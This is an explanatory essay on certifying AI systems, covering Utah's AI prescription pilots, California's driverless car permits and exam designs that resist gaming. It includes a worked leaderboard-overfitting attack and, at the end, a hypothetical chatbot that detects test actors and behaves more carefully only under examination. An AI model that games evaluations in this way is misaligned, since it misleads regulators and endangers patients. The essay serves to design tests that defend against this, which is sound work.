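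Nolla's agreement sets a pass mark, which Doctronic's lacked. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), doctors must agree with at least 95% of Nolla's prescriptions before it can advance, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a case in which the patient should not have the drug and must go to a doctor. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the 95% mark, but the 97% it reached with a second doctor would meet it, so the rule for handling disagreements between reviewers can decide the result.

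Nolla's phases are short. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports 100 patients with review beforehand and 400 with weekly review afterwards, followed by monthly checks of at least 10%. If doctors would agree with an app 91% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 10% chance of reaching 95% on 100 prescriptions. The rule about hard stops is also weaker than it looks. If ten of the first 100 patients had a reason not to take the drug, an app that misses one such reason in ten would catch all ten about 35% of the time. Acne creams are a sensible place to accept that risk, since the usual side effects are redness and peeling. Nolla also met the medical board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

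The state is considering whether to make the model permanent. One option in its slides for the board copies a doctor's career, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. The comparison leaves out that residency teaches as well as tests. A resident who learns from one mistake is less likely to make similar ones. Doctronic's software learns from its supervisors only if the company retrains or retunes it.

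### Driverless cars in California

California has run a similar sequence for longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, testing it without one, and deploying it to the public. Under rules revised in 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, in one stage before it can move to the next. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

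A minimum distance is easier to check than "consistent safety", but 50,000 miles is short. Americans have roughly one police-reported crash per half-million miles, so a car as safe as an ordinary driver would usually finish the stage without one, as would a car that crashes twice as often. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'.

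For the rest, the state relies on its power to withdraw permits. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV, which had given Cruise a deployment permit in September 2021, suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Regulators could respond quickly because a crash happens in public and the car records it. But a patient who has a stroke two months after a bad renewal may end up in a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic, and the company has to report only the harm of which it "becomes aware".

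### What supervisors can and cannot see

Supervised practice exposes the system to cases that no examiner wrote. In Utah these include blurred photographs of pill bottles, patients who forget what else they take, and drugs whose dose changed last week. Practice also shows how much work the system passes back to doctors, which an examination would not show because nobody has to handle the cases escalated during it. It can also reveal who uses the product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy admits that it does not know how Doctronic's users differ from other patients, which makes it hard to predict how the service would perform if everyone used it.

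Doctronic's doctors relied on the information the AI had gathered to decide whether a renewal was appropriate, so they could miss problems it had failed to ask about. For example, a recent fall makes a blood thinner more dangerous. If the AI didn't ask about falls, a reviewer reading the same summary might approve the renewal too, and their agreement would count in the AI's favour. A reviewer who telephones a random sample of patients and takes their histories again would catch some of these omissions.

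People also defer to machines. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested reading that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct reading 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. Qazi and colleagues found a smaller effect in a second trial in Pakistan, with 44 doctors who had been trained to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice in three of six cases scored 73%, while those whose advice had no planted errors scored 85%.

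A supervised record overstates an AI's accuracy when reviewers defer to the AI. Suppose 8% of an AI's proposals are wrong, and reviewers who see each proposal before making their own decision catch only half of the errors. The record will show 96% agreement, enough to meet Nolla's threshold, although the AI is right only 92% of the time. Doctronic's reviewers questioned 9% of its proposals, so they were not approving everything, but that figure does not show how many errors they missed. The state could find out by having some doctors decide before they see the AI's proposal, or by adding cases with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

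Even attentive reviewers miss rare harms. If none of the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases were seriously harmed, that would rule out only a rate of serious harm above about one in 400. A rate of one in 1,000 would still be possible, and at that rate a service with 100,000 patients a year would seriously harm about 100 of them. Phase three covers more patients, but reviewers read fewer of their cases. If the AI made 20 dangerous renewals in a month, a random 5% check would miss all of them about 36% of the time, and a 10% check about 12% of the time. Finding such harms requires tracking what happens to patients through hospital and death records, as the studies of doctors' examination scores did.

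## Examination designs that resist gaming

Supervising doctors miss rare harms, so as few unfit systems as possible should reach the supervised stage. Professional examiners and the organisers of machine-learning competitions have devised several ways to make examinations harder to pass without competence. Each prevents some kinds of false pass but not others.

### Secret questions

ARC Prize keeps part of every version of its puzzle benchmark secret and lets anyone practise on the public tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2* describes two hidden sets: a semi-private one for commercial models that run on their makers' servers, and a fully private one for self-contained programs that competitors submit. Testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to the company's servers, while a self-contained program can run where its author can't see them.

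Companies must agree not to keep the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize accepts that some may leak anyway, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked, but the gap also narrows when a model solves nearly everything.

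Keeping the questions secret protects the second premise, that the candidate had not seen them, but it can conflict with the fifth, that the system deployed is the one examined. ARC Prize turns off web search because a model's search queries could leak the hidden tasks online. This does no harm in a puzzle test, but it would mean testing a medical assistant without the web search it normally uses. An examiner could instead give the assistant an offline copy of the reference pages it needs, provided the product on sale uses the same copy.

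Keeping a test secret also limits who can take it. Among commercial models, ARC Prize tests only those from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that such companies need models that work outside the benchmark. It spends at most $10,000 on a run and tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool. A small company with a good medical product would need an exam with looser entry rules.

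### Secret questions for a secret model

An evaluator who doesn't trust a company's promise to delete the questions could ask for a copy of the model, but companies rarely hand over their weights. Both sides could send their secrets to a third party, one of the arrangements described in *TRUCE* (2024), but then both have to trust the third party. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The test runs in four steps:

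1. One side rents the enclave and starts the agreed software.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software, and each side checks that it matches what they agreed.
3. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both over encrypted connections.
4. Once both sides have approved the code, the model answers the questions. The enclave releases the results to whoever was meant to receive them, and shuts down.

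The developer's code could still leak the questions, and the developer may not want to show all of it. The scheme lets the developer hide parts of the code only if they call nothing but approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere.

A 2024 trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used an old public model, GPT-2, and a few public biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took less than two hours. The 2026 trial involved real secrets on both sides. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from the AILuminate benchmark's reserve of dangerous requests that no model had ever processed. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort.

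The trial did not fully meet its design. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too long. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire against them, and here the cloud provider also owned the model. The evaluators knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. A regulator could insist on another company's cloud, but the developer would have to send its weights to a competitor's machines. Larger models would also need many linked machines, which the team has not yet tried.

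### Questions renewed on a schedule

LiveBench lets its questions become public and then replaces them. It started with 18 tasks in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024). Many of the questions came from recent competitions, news articles and scientific papers. Each update replaces about a sixth of the roughly 1,000 questions, so the whole set turns over in about six months, and the newest sixth stays private for a month. *Position* (2026) reports that the benchmark had grown to 21 datasets in seven categories by May 2026.

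Questions from recent sources may still appear in a model's training data. Some of the first mathematics questions came from competitions up to 11 months old, with the wording and the order of the answers changed. Training data collected up to the previous month could have included the originals. The updates also need steady work. White and colleagues limit this work by ranking at most 50 models, which still means up to 10,000 new answers a month.

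Replacing questions makes it harder to keep the difficulty constant. LiveBench replaces its oldest and easiest tasks first. Suppose a model scores 60% overall, including 84% on one sixth of the questions. If the examiner replaces that sixth with questions on which the model scores 48%, its overall score falls to 54%. With a pass mark of 55%, the same model would now fail.

LiveBench is designed to rank strong models, so it drops easy tasks and aims for questions that the best models get right 30% to 70% of the time. A licensing examination needs many of the questions that LiveBench would discard, because the examiner wants to be sure that the candidate knows what every competent nurse knows, such as that a child who cannot be woken needs an ambulance.

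Examiners of people usually keep difficulty steady by reusing some old questions in each new exam, which gives those questions more time to leak. Examiners of AI systems can instead store an openly released model, run it on both the old and new exams, and lower the pass mark if its score drops. A person could not serve this purpose because they would have changed between the two exams. Examiners need several stored models, because a changed question may be harder for one model but easier for others.

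Test sets by the same makers can differ in difficulty. In the first version of ARC Prize's benchmark, the public tasks were easier than the semi-private ones, and in the third they were harder. For the second version, ARC Prize calibrated all the sets to within one percentage point of each other. It will verify an outside submission to that version only if the public and semi-private scores are within three points of each other. That limit may be too strict. If a system can solve half of all such tasks, its scores on two independently drawn sets of 120 would differ by more than three points about two-thirds of the time.

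Changes to the scoring rules can also shift scores while the questions stay the same. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists two such changes to the third version of ARC-AGI on 14 April. Players are now compared with the median human instead of the second-best one, and the maximum score for each level is higher. The same play could therefore earn more points after that date.

### Questions from a generator

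A program can write new questions at the start of every sitting, so nobody can leak the answers in advance. LiveBench generates some of its mathematics questions this way and inserts typing errors into new scientific abstracts. It also builds logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out attributes such as the food and hobby of each person in a line. With three people and three attributes there are 216 possible arrangements, and with five of each there are about 25 billion.

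But a developer who has the generator, or can write a similar one, can produce unlimited practice material. Generated questions therefore protect the second premise almost completely but do little to protect the third, honest preparation. Whether that matters depends on the skill. Practising a million dose calculations with varied weights and syrup strengths mostly teaches a model to calculate doses, while practising a million line-up puzzles may teach it little beyond how to solve line-up puzzles.

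A generator also needs a rule for working out the right answer, and a mistake in that rule can make the answer key wrong. For example, a template might multiply a patient's weight by 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram. For a 70 kg teenager it gives 1,050 mg, although the usual maximum single dose for an adult is 1,000 mg. A candidate that answered 1,000 mg would be marked wrong. Reviewers should therefore test templates on extreme values as well as typical ones.

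Questions that test judgement are harder to generate than arithmetic questions, because no formula gives the right advice for a frightened parent. A simulator can produce the parent's side of the conversation, but someone still has to decide what the candidate should have done.

### Limits on attempts and feedback

Every score a developer receives reveals something about the hidden questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much damage repeated feedback can do. They gave an imaginary analyst 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could predict new labels better than a coin toss. Half were for training and half were held out.

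The analyst kept the columns of numbers that happened to agree with the labels in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule scored over 63% on both the training half and the held-out half, but 50% on fresh data. The held-out half failed as a check because the analyst had already used it to choose the columns.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, answers through a gatekeeper. The developer has a practice set, and the gatekeeper holds a secret set of the same kind:

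1. The gatekeeper works out the candidate's score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, the gatekeeper reports only the practice score, which the developer already knew.
3. If they differ by more, the gatekeeper reports the secret score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the gatekeeper stops answering.

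Suppose the threshold is four points. If a version scores 80% in practice and 78% on the secret set, its developer is told 80%. If another version scores 92% in practice after heavy coaching but 79% on the secret set, its developer is told "about 79%" and uses up one unit of the budget. In the experiment with random labels, the gatekeeper's reported scores stayed within the threshold of the true scores.

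In theory, the gatekeeper can answer an enormous number of queries as long as few of them reveal coaching. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts the limit on these bad queries at roughly the square of the number of secret questions. But the proof requires very large question sets. By the formulas of Dwork and colleagues, answering ten queries to within five points, with a budget of one and a 5% risk of error, would take about four million questions. They used looser settings in their own experiment and did not intend the proven values for direct use. An examiner with 300 questions can still use the method, but without the proven guarantee. The gatekeeper should also not decide who passes, because it would report 61% for a candidate who scored 61% on the practice questions and 58% on the secret ones.

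Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for competitions, where entrants submit again and again and a public table shows their best scores. The organiser reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's best reported score by more than a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again. With a margin of two points, five versions of a model might fare like this:

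| Version | Score on the secret questions | Score reported |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60.3% | 60% |
| B | 61.5% | 60% |
| C | 58.9% | 60% |
| D | 62.7% | 62% |
| E | 63.8% | 62% |

The developer cannot tell that B did better than C, so it cannot use the difference to tune the next version. After the first report of 60%, the score in the table can rise at most 20 more times, however many versions the developer submits.

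Without this safeguard, a developer could submit random answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions, keep the submissions that score at least 50%, and take their majority answer to each question. The kept submissions are right slightly more often than chance, and taking the majority combines these small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the majority answers would score about 61% on those questions and 50% on any others.

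Blum and Hardt ran this attack against an ordinary leaderboard and against the Ladder. The ordinary leaderboard gave scores that were far too good, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from luck. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a competition to predict photo quality. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little gaming had occurred in that competition, so this result shows only that the Ladder does not distort an honest contest. The evidence that it stops gaming comes from the artificial attack.

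An entrant with several accounts can get around the limit on feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed to keep the error down grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI company could submit through subsidiaries or customers, so the examiner would have to check who built each model. Limiting feedback also doesn't stop the questions from leaking, since the model still reads them.

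In ARC Prize's 2025 competition, entrants saw their scores on a semi-private test set on a live leaderboard, but the organisers used the fully private set only once, after entries had closed, to award the prizes. A licensing body could similarly give limited feedback on one set and allow a single final attempt on another.

### Adaptive testing

In an adaptive test, the computer picks each question according to how the candidate has done so far. The usual basis is item response theory, which places candidates and questions on one scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

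P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1.5, a candidate one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 82% of the time, and a candidate one unit below it does so 18% of the time.

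An examiner learns most from a question when the outcome is uncertain. The question's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), which peaks where ability θ equals difficulty b. With a at 1.5, a well-matched question carries about five and a half times as much information as one that is two units too easy. An adaptive test can therefore place a candidate with far fewer questions, which exposes less of the secret bank to each candidate. With the same number of questions, it gives a more precise score, which helps with the first premise, fair sampling.

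The formula assumes that anyone who can answer hard questions can almost certainly answer easy ones. This is roughly true for people in one profession, but it may not be true for a model. For example, suppose examiners use nurses' answers to set the difficulty of questions about a particular emergency at −2. The formula predicts that a model with an estimated ability of 2 will miss 0.25% of these questions. If the model actually misses 10%, the examination is unlikely to reveal it, because each question provides about a hundredth as much information as a well-matched one, so the computer will hardly ever ask it.

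Examiners could instead estimate each question's difficulty from models' answers, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does, but these estimates go out of date. If none of the models used for calibration could answer a group of questions, the method cannot rank those questions by difficulty, and an adaptive test will soon be giving a stronger new model little else. Leaks also distort the estimates, because a question that many models have memorised looks easy. In a licensing examination, adaptive testing is safest for measuring general knowledge, alongside a fixed set of emergency scenarios that every candidate must respond to.

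### Follow-up questions and simulated clients

In an oral examination, the examiner can ask why the candidate gave an answer and then change the case, and the developer can't list all the follow-ups in advance. Suppose the examiner plays a parent whose child has a fever, and a chatbot says to treat it at home. The examiner then mentions a rash that does not fade when a glass is pressed against it, a possible sign of meningitis. A candidate that understands the case will now say to call an ambulance, while one that has rehearsed the standard fever advice may repeat it.

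A simulated client also tests whether the candidate can find out what is wrong before advising. Actors are expensive, and two actors may play the same parent differently. A second language model costs much less and doesn't tire, but in the British trial simulated users got better results than real ones. Examiners could make the simulated parent leave things out, misspell words and answer a different question from the one the candidate asked. They would still have to compare the simulated parent's conversations with records of real ones.

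Someone then has to mark hundreds of conversations. White and colleagues note that language models used as judges make mistakes, often prefer their own answers to those of other models, and favour longer answers. In the Polish procurement examination, a model gave passing marks to three judgments that the official examiners had failed. LiveBench avoids the problem by asking only questions with a checkable answer, but this excludes most of what makes a conversation with a worried parent difficult.

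An imperfect automated marker can still be useful if its error rates are known. Let p be the true share of unsafe conversations, s the share of unsafe conversations that the marker flags, and f the share of safe ones that it flags by mistake. Then:

share flagged = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If an automated marker catches 70% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a candidate that is unsafe in 5% of conversations will have 13% flagged. The examiner can work backwards from 13% to 5%. But the marker's error rates may differ between candidates. Suppose the marker is more lenient with a long-winded candidate and catches only half of its unsafe conversations. That candidate could be unsafe in 8% of conversations and look as safe as the first, because about 13% would still be flagged. Clinicians therefore need to mark a random sample of every candidate's conversations, including ones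 that the automated marker has approved.

### A common, supervised examination

Human examinations have invigilators, fixed dates and the same paper for everyone. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI called PeerBench. Many outside contributors would write secret tests, and a central server would record a fingerprint of each test, a short code that changes if anyone alters the test. Reviewers would rate the tests, better tests would count for more, and every test would be published once it was retired. Contributors and reviewers would deposit money that they could lose for misconduct.

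The fairest design gives all models the same unseen test at the same time and then retires it. With 300 questions per test, examining ten products together also takes only 300 new questions, rather than the 3,000 needed to examine them separately. However, developers would have to wait for the next sitting, and results from different sittings would be hard to compare. The prototype mainly tests models on request, and Wohnig and colleagues admit that a company may then have already seen a question when one of its earlier models was tested. The plan also calls for models to run in a sealed environment, but the prototype sends its questions to the developers' own services, so the examination is not yet closely supervised.

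PeerBench protects the second premise and makes it harder for a developer to report only its best results. The published plan gives no results from a trial of the complete system, and some of its rules look open to gaming. Reviewers gain standing when their ratings match the consensus, and they can see the other reviews of the same test, so a reviewer who is the only one to notice an error would gain more standing by keeping quiet. A test's weight is 0.7 times its quality score, which ranges from −1 to 2, plus up to 0.6 for its author's reputation. A test that reviewers rate at 0 could therefore still carry 30% of the maximum weight if a well-regarded contributor wrote it. The fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the test, but the author could still have shared it with a friend at an AI company.

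Wohnig and colleagues suggest that a neutral body such as the US standards institute NIST could run the examination, funded by modest fees and some public money. They would leave old questions open for practice so that researchers could keep experimenting freely.

### What secrecy costs

When a design hides the questions, outsiders cannot check whether they are any good. The faults in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath show that even questions carefully prepared by experts can be flawed. A company that fails a secret examination cannot show that the answer key was wrong, and a patient cannot find out whether the examination covered people like her.

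Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the centre should publish a set of evaluations beside its classified ones. He replies to the objection that publication helps people evade the tests by saying that the algorithms protecting government computers are public too, and that people trust them for that reason. The comparison supports publishing the methods but not the questions, because a public encryption algorithm still depends on a secret key, and the unused questions in an examination serve the same purpose as that key. An examiner can publish the list of topics, the marking rules, the harness and the pass mark without revealing any questions.

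Examiners can also check secret questions without publishing them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in the second version of the benchmark was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training, which is good evidence that the tasks have answers. For a medical exam, clinicians who did not write the questions could take it under a duty of confidentiality. If 5% of the questions are faulty, a review of 60 chosen at random will include at least one faulty question about 95% of the time. Reviewers from the same profession may share the question writers' blind spots, so the examiner should also publish each exam after use. Outsiders can then find errors before the next sitting, and the examiner can correct the results of any candidate that failed because of them.

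### A staged examination for one job

Suppose a health service wants a chatbot to advise parents at night about children with a fever. It may state a dose of paracetamol, and it must choose between care at home, an appointment the next day and an ambulance. Before the examination, the company registers the exact model, instructions, tools and harness, and the certificate will cover only that combination. The candidate then faces three stages:

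| Stage | Design | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| One: doses | 3,000 newly generated questions, worded like parents' messages | No dangerous dose |
| Two: written cases | 300 secret cases, 100 of them emergencies, used once in a common sitting inside an enclave | Every emergency recognised, and no more needless referrals than experienced nurses make on the same cases |
| Three: conversations | 200 conversations with actors, 100 of them emergencies in which the vital symptom emerges late or only if the candidate asks | The same standard as stage two |

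Companies may practise dose questions as much as they like, because that practice is part of the job. They get one attempt at stage two in each of the year's two sittings, and until the examiner publishes the used cases, they learn only whether they passed. The limit on referrals matters because a chatbot that always says "call an ambulance" would be marked as recognising every emergency. Clinicians mark all 100 emergency conversations in stage three. Software marks the rest, and clinicians check a random sample. The examiner does not use adaptive testing, because it would skip the simple emergencies. To detect changes in difficulty, the examiner runs two or three stored models on each new paper.

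At 20 minutes each, the conversations would take about 67 hours of actors' time per candidate. They would give good protection against moderately bad systems. A chatbot that misses 2% of emergencies would have a 13% chance of passing the 100 in stage two. If its mistakes in stage three are independent of those in stage two, it would pass both stages less than 2% of the time. Its chance of passing both at least once in four sittings would be about 7%.

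The examination is much less likely to catch rarer failures. A chatbot that misses one emergency in 200 would pass both stages about 37% of the time, and in a service that handles 1,000 emergencies a year it would miss about five. Requiring a perfect score also fails some good candidates. One that misses only one emergency in 1,000 would fail about 18% of the time.

Gaps in the cases would let other systems pass. If no author or actor included a child just back from a country with malaria, a chatbot that never asks about travel could pass every stage at every sitting. Publishing the used cases may help outside doctors notice the omission, but it also shows companies which warning signs the examiner favours. A company could then train its chatbot to ask about those signs, and new cases built around them would not reveal what else it fails to ask.

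A chatbot could also recognise an actor. Actors' messages are more like real parents' messages than printed cases are, but they may be calmer and better spelled. A system that takes more care when it detects these differences would be certified and then behave worse with real parents. Doctors who supervise its first months could compare how cautious it is with real parents and with actors. Unlike actors, who have no reason to ignore correct advice, some real parents would read it and not follow it, and the doctors would see this too.
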